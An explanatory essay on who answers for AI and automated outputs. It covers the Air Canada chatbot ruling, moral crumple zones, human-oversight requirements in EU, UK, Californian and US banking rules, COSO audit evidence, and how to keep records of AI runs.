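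Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that the customer, Moffatt, did not have to check one part of the website against another. He won about C$812, including interest and fees.

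A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. A company that puts an automated system in front of customers will find it hard to argue that the system is responsible for its own output. The company's contract with the vendor may let it recover some of the money, but the customer can still claim from the company.

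### The owner of a release rule

Inside the organisation, the natural choice to answer for an automatically released output is the owner of the control that should have stopped it. The accounts payable manager should be able to say why the duplicate window is 14 days, which tests supported that choice and how many duplicates have gone out since.

If the company tolerates one duplicate a month and this is the first since the summer, the manager can defend the result. If it is the fourth this month, the manager has to change the control or explain why not. Owning a control therefore means answering for the error rate the company chose to accept, rather than for each error.

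One person rarely controls everything that produced an output. COSO suggests a responsibility matrix that assigns prompts, retrieval data and transformation rules separately. It also says organisations should set out in advance the consequences for negligent oversight of AI. Such consequences are fair only if the person had a real chance to oversee the AI.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people with little control over an automated system can be blamed for its failures. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

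One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts blamed the operators, who had acted on misleading information from equipment that other people had designed.

An approval step can put a reviewer in the same position. Suppose a manager requires a clerk to approve all 400 daily payments in 5 hours. The clerk has 45 seconds for each payment, although a proper review takes 6 minutes. The clerk's name is on every payment, but the manager who set the workload has far more influence over how many errors go out.

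Elish's argument is based on case studies, so it can't show how often this happens, and it doesn't excuse every careless reviewer. A clerk who had the invoice, the order, six minutes and the authority to refuse, but opened neither document, shares responsibility for the mistake. To check whether a reviewer really had that authority, an investigator could look at what happened to earlier rejections. If a supervisor reversed nearly all of them, or the payments went out anyway, the reviewer's authority was only nominal.

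### What the law asks of a reviewer

European, British and Californian laws already ask whether human involvement is real, but mainly for decisions that seriously affect individuals.

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for a high-risk AI system between its provider and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

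High-risk uses include recruitment, judging individuals' creditworthiness and deciding who gets a place at a school. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already under EU safety law.

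Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies now, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as refusing them a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result.

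Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied this reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and found that its human review was little more than symbolic.

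The EU's Court of Justice went further in a case that year about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated scores, and banks made the lending decisions. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. So adding a person at the end of a process may change little if the software has in effect already decided.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new test, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, the organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. UK organisations now have more freedom to automate significant decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive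 data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

California's privacy regulations contain the most specific test of human involvement. A reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business counts as having decided without human involvement.

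| Law | Decisions or uses it covers | What it requires of human involvement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses, such as recruitment and consumer credit scoring | Competent, trained people who can override or stop the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Real involvement, unless an exception applies | Now |
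| UK data protection law | Significant decisions about a person | Meaningful involvement, or safeguards that include human intervention on request | Since February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Significant decisions on lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare | Understanding, analysis and authority, or else duties such as notice and, in many cases, an opt-out | 1 January 2027 for businesses already using such systems |

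None of these laws requires a person to read every AI output. The GDPR comes fairly close, because it requires a person to be properly involved in each significant decision that fits none of its exceptions. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, the AI Act will also require two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

A payment to a corporate supplier will rarely fall under any of the four. If the company making the payment also used AI to reject job applicants, all four could apply, depending on where the applicants were. The company should therefore check the legal position for each use rather than for each model, since it may use one model for both.

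The laws also set no minimum time per case, but a reviewer with 45 seconds for each rejected applicant could hardly meet California's requirement to analyse the output together with other relevant information. An organisation that relies on reviewers to satisfy these tests should record their workload and the share of errors they catch, as well as their job titles.

### What US bank regulators expect

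On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. They expect the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance does cover traditional statistical models and other AI. The footnote says a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance.

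The guidance covers only part of a typical system. If a bank ran the payment assistant, the guidance would cover a statistical fraud score used in the process, but not the language model that reads invoices. It also wouldn't cover the fixed rule that looks for duplicates, because the regulators exclude simple rule-based software too. The bank would still have to govern all three together, since one wrong payment might pass through each of them.

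*Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, concludes that generative and agentic AI, though excluded from the guidance, remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance at banks. The guidance contains no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) confirms that non-compliance "alone" will not bring supervisory criticism. But regulators can act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

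The guidance's principle of *effective challenge* would suit generative AI well. It means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find a problem, enough independence to report it and enough standing in the organisation to get it fixed. A person in a moral crumple zone lacks the standing to get problems fixed.

The regulators have not settled on an approach. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask for information about how banks use generative and agentic AI. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine bank examination. Examiners ask, among other things, how banks structure human review, but they have not required particular practices.

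The OCC's November framework for examiners distinguishes two kinds of oversight. As Morrison Foerster explains, a person *in the loop* reviews and approves an output before it takes effect, while a person *on the loop* monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and used the stricter form of oversight, so a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

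"Practical ability" is the important part of the second definition. An employee who watches the payment company's 4 p.m. batch build up during the day can stop a suspicious payment. If each payment left within a second, the same employee would have the same authority but could only report a suspicious payment afterwards.

### The White House accord

Separate commitments cover the companies that develop the models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

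On 3 December the companies and the administration set dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. The companies are also to announce a process for introducing internal controls, including ones that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
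- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding. Even if every company meets its deadlines, the audits will cover the developers' models. An auditor at OpenAI or Anthropic will not know that a customer chose a 14-day window for duplicates, so customers can't treat the developer's audit as evidence that their own controls work.

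### Relying on an AI output or repeating the work

Accountants face a similar problem when they must prove that a control over financial reporting worked. A manager's approval may look like evidence of human review even if the manager saw only the AI's answer. COSO therefore distinguishes relying on an AI output from *re-performance*, in which a person does the work again. Its example is matching journal entries, the individual records in a company's accounts, to their supporting documents.

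| | Reliance | Re-performance |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Matches entries to documents | Suggests matches |
| What the person does | Approves the posting using only the AI's output | Repeats the match for all entries or a sample, and documents the review and approval |
| Evidence to keep | The prompt, configuration and model version, the reason for the choice of sample, how staff resolved exceptions, and enough records to show that the control was well designed and worked | A record of the repeated work and the approval, with proportionately less evidence about the AI |

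An approval gate can still rely on the AI, however senior the approver, depending on what the approver examined. A manager who opens the supporting document and works out the match provides independent evidence, but if the manager reads the AI's explanation and agrees with it, the company has to show that the AI was reliable.

COSO treats samples generously. Suppose the AI matches 400 entries and a person repeats 60 without finding an error. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be almost 5%, or nearly 20 wrong matches. The other 340 entries depend on the AI, whatever the company calls the arrangement. An auditor should ask how many entries the person repeated, and how the person chose them, before accepting less evidence about the AI.

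### A record that lets an outsider reconstruct a run

Whoever has to answer for an output needs to find out what happened, often months later and sometimes after the people involved have left. For the reissued $2,400 invoice, a full record might contain the following:

| Item | What the company keeps |
|---|---|
| Input | The reissued invoice exactly as it arrived |
| Versions | The model, its settings, the prompt and the duplicate rule in use that day |
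| Sources | The order and the earlier payments that the system compared |
| Output | The payment that the assistant proposed |
| Flags | Every check that ran, with its result, including those that found nothing |
| Reviewer | "None: automatic release", with the name of the person who approved the release rule |
| Reason | The conditions that allowed the release or, for a reviewed payment, the reviewer's reason |
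| Action | The bank's confirmation, with the time, amount and account |
| Reversal | The later deduction from the supplier's next invoice, and who authorised it |

The company has to save the output because the model may answer differently next time, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version of the model by the time anyone asks about the output. If the system makes a payment, the record should also contain the bank's confirmation, because an instruction to pay proves only that the system sent it. Operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem when they took a control-room light to mean that a valve had closed, though the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent.

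An empty reviewer field could mean either that nobody needed to review the payment or that the software failed to record who did. Writing "none" and naming the release rule removes the doubt and lets the investigator find someone who can explain the decision. For a payment that a person did review, the company should also keep the case file as it appeared at the time. Otherwise an investigator may blame the reviewer for missing a document that arrived a day later.

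Where AI affects something significant, COSO asks for more technical detail, including system messages, parameters and any plug-ins the model used. It also recommends a log of repairs with the cause of each problem, the correction and the result of a later test. These records will not show with certainty why the model gave a particular answer.

The assistant must not be able to edit the record, and neither should the staff whose decisions it documents. The company can test the record by giving an internal auditor ten old payments, including some that were released automatically, and asking what happened in each. If the auditor has to phone the accounts team to find out, the record is incomplete.

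### Privacy and storage cost

Text and scanned invoices are cheap to store. If each of the company's 100,000 runs a year produces one megabyte of records, the company will have 700 gigabytes after seven years, which would cost $14 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Video, long recordings of coding agents or several copies of large databases would cost much more, and somebody has to keep any archive searchable.

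Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less. The archive would hold bank details, correspondence and perhaps passwords that somebody pasted into a prompt, so a thief who got into it could do more damage than the original errors. An employer could also use it for surveillance, because it would show how fast each reviewer worked. The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and keep it no longer than necessary. Morrison Foerster notes that banks may also have to consider the new data that AI creates in prompts, outputs and logs, and to review their privacy measures when the model, vendor or purpose changes.

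The company can meet most of both needs by storing less in each record. If the invoice is already in the accounts archive, the run's record can point to it and include a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered the file. The company still has to keep the original invoice for as long as it may need to explain the payment, because the hash can't replace it. It can also remove passwords from prompts before saving them, restrict access to the full record and log each time someone opens it.

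Retention periods should depend on the use. A draft of an internal meeting summary may need no record after a few weeks, while tax and accounting laws often require companies to keep payment records for years. A company needs to keep its customer-service chatbot's answers for at least as long as customers can bring claims over them. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer he received, and a company that has deleted its own copy may be unable to dispute a customer's screenshot. Once a dispute begins, the company should suspend deletion of records from the runs involved.
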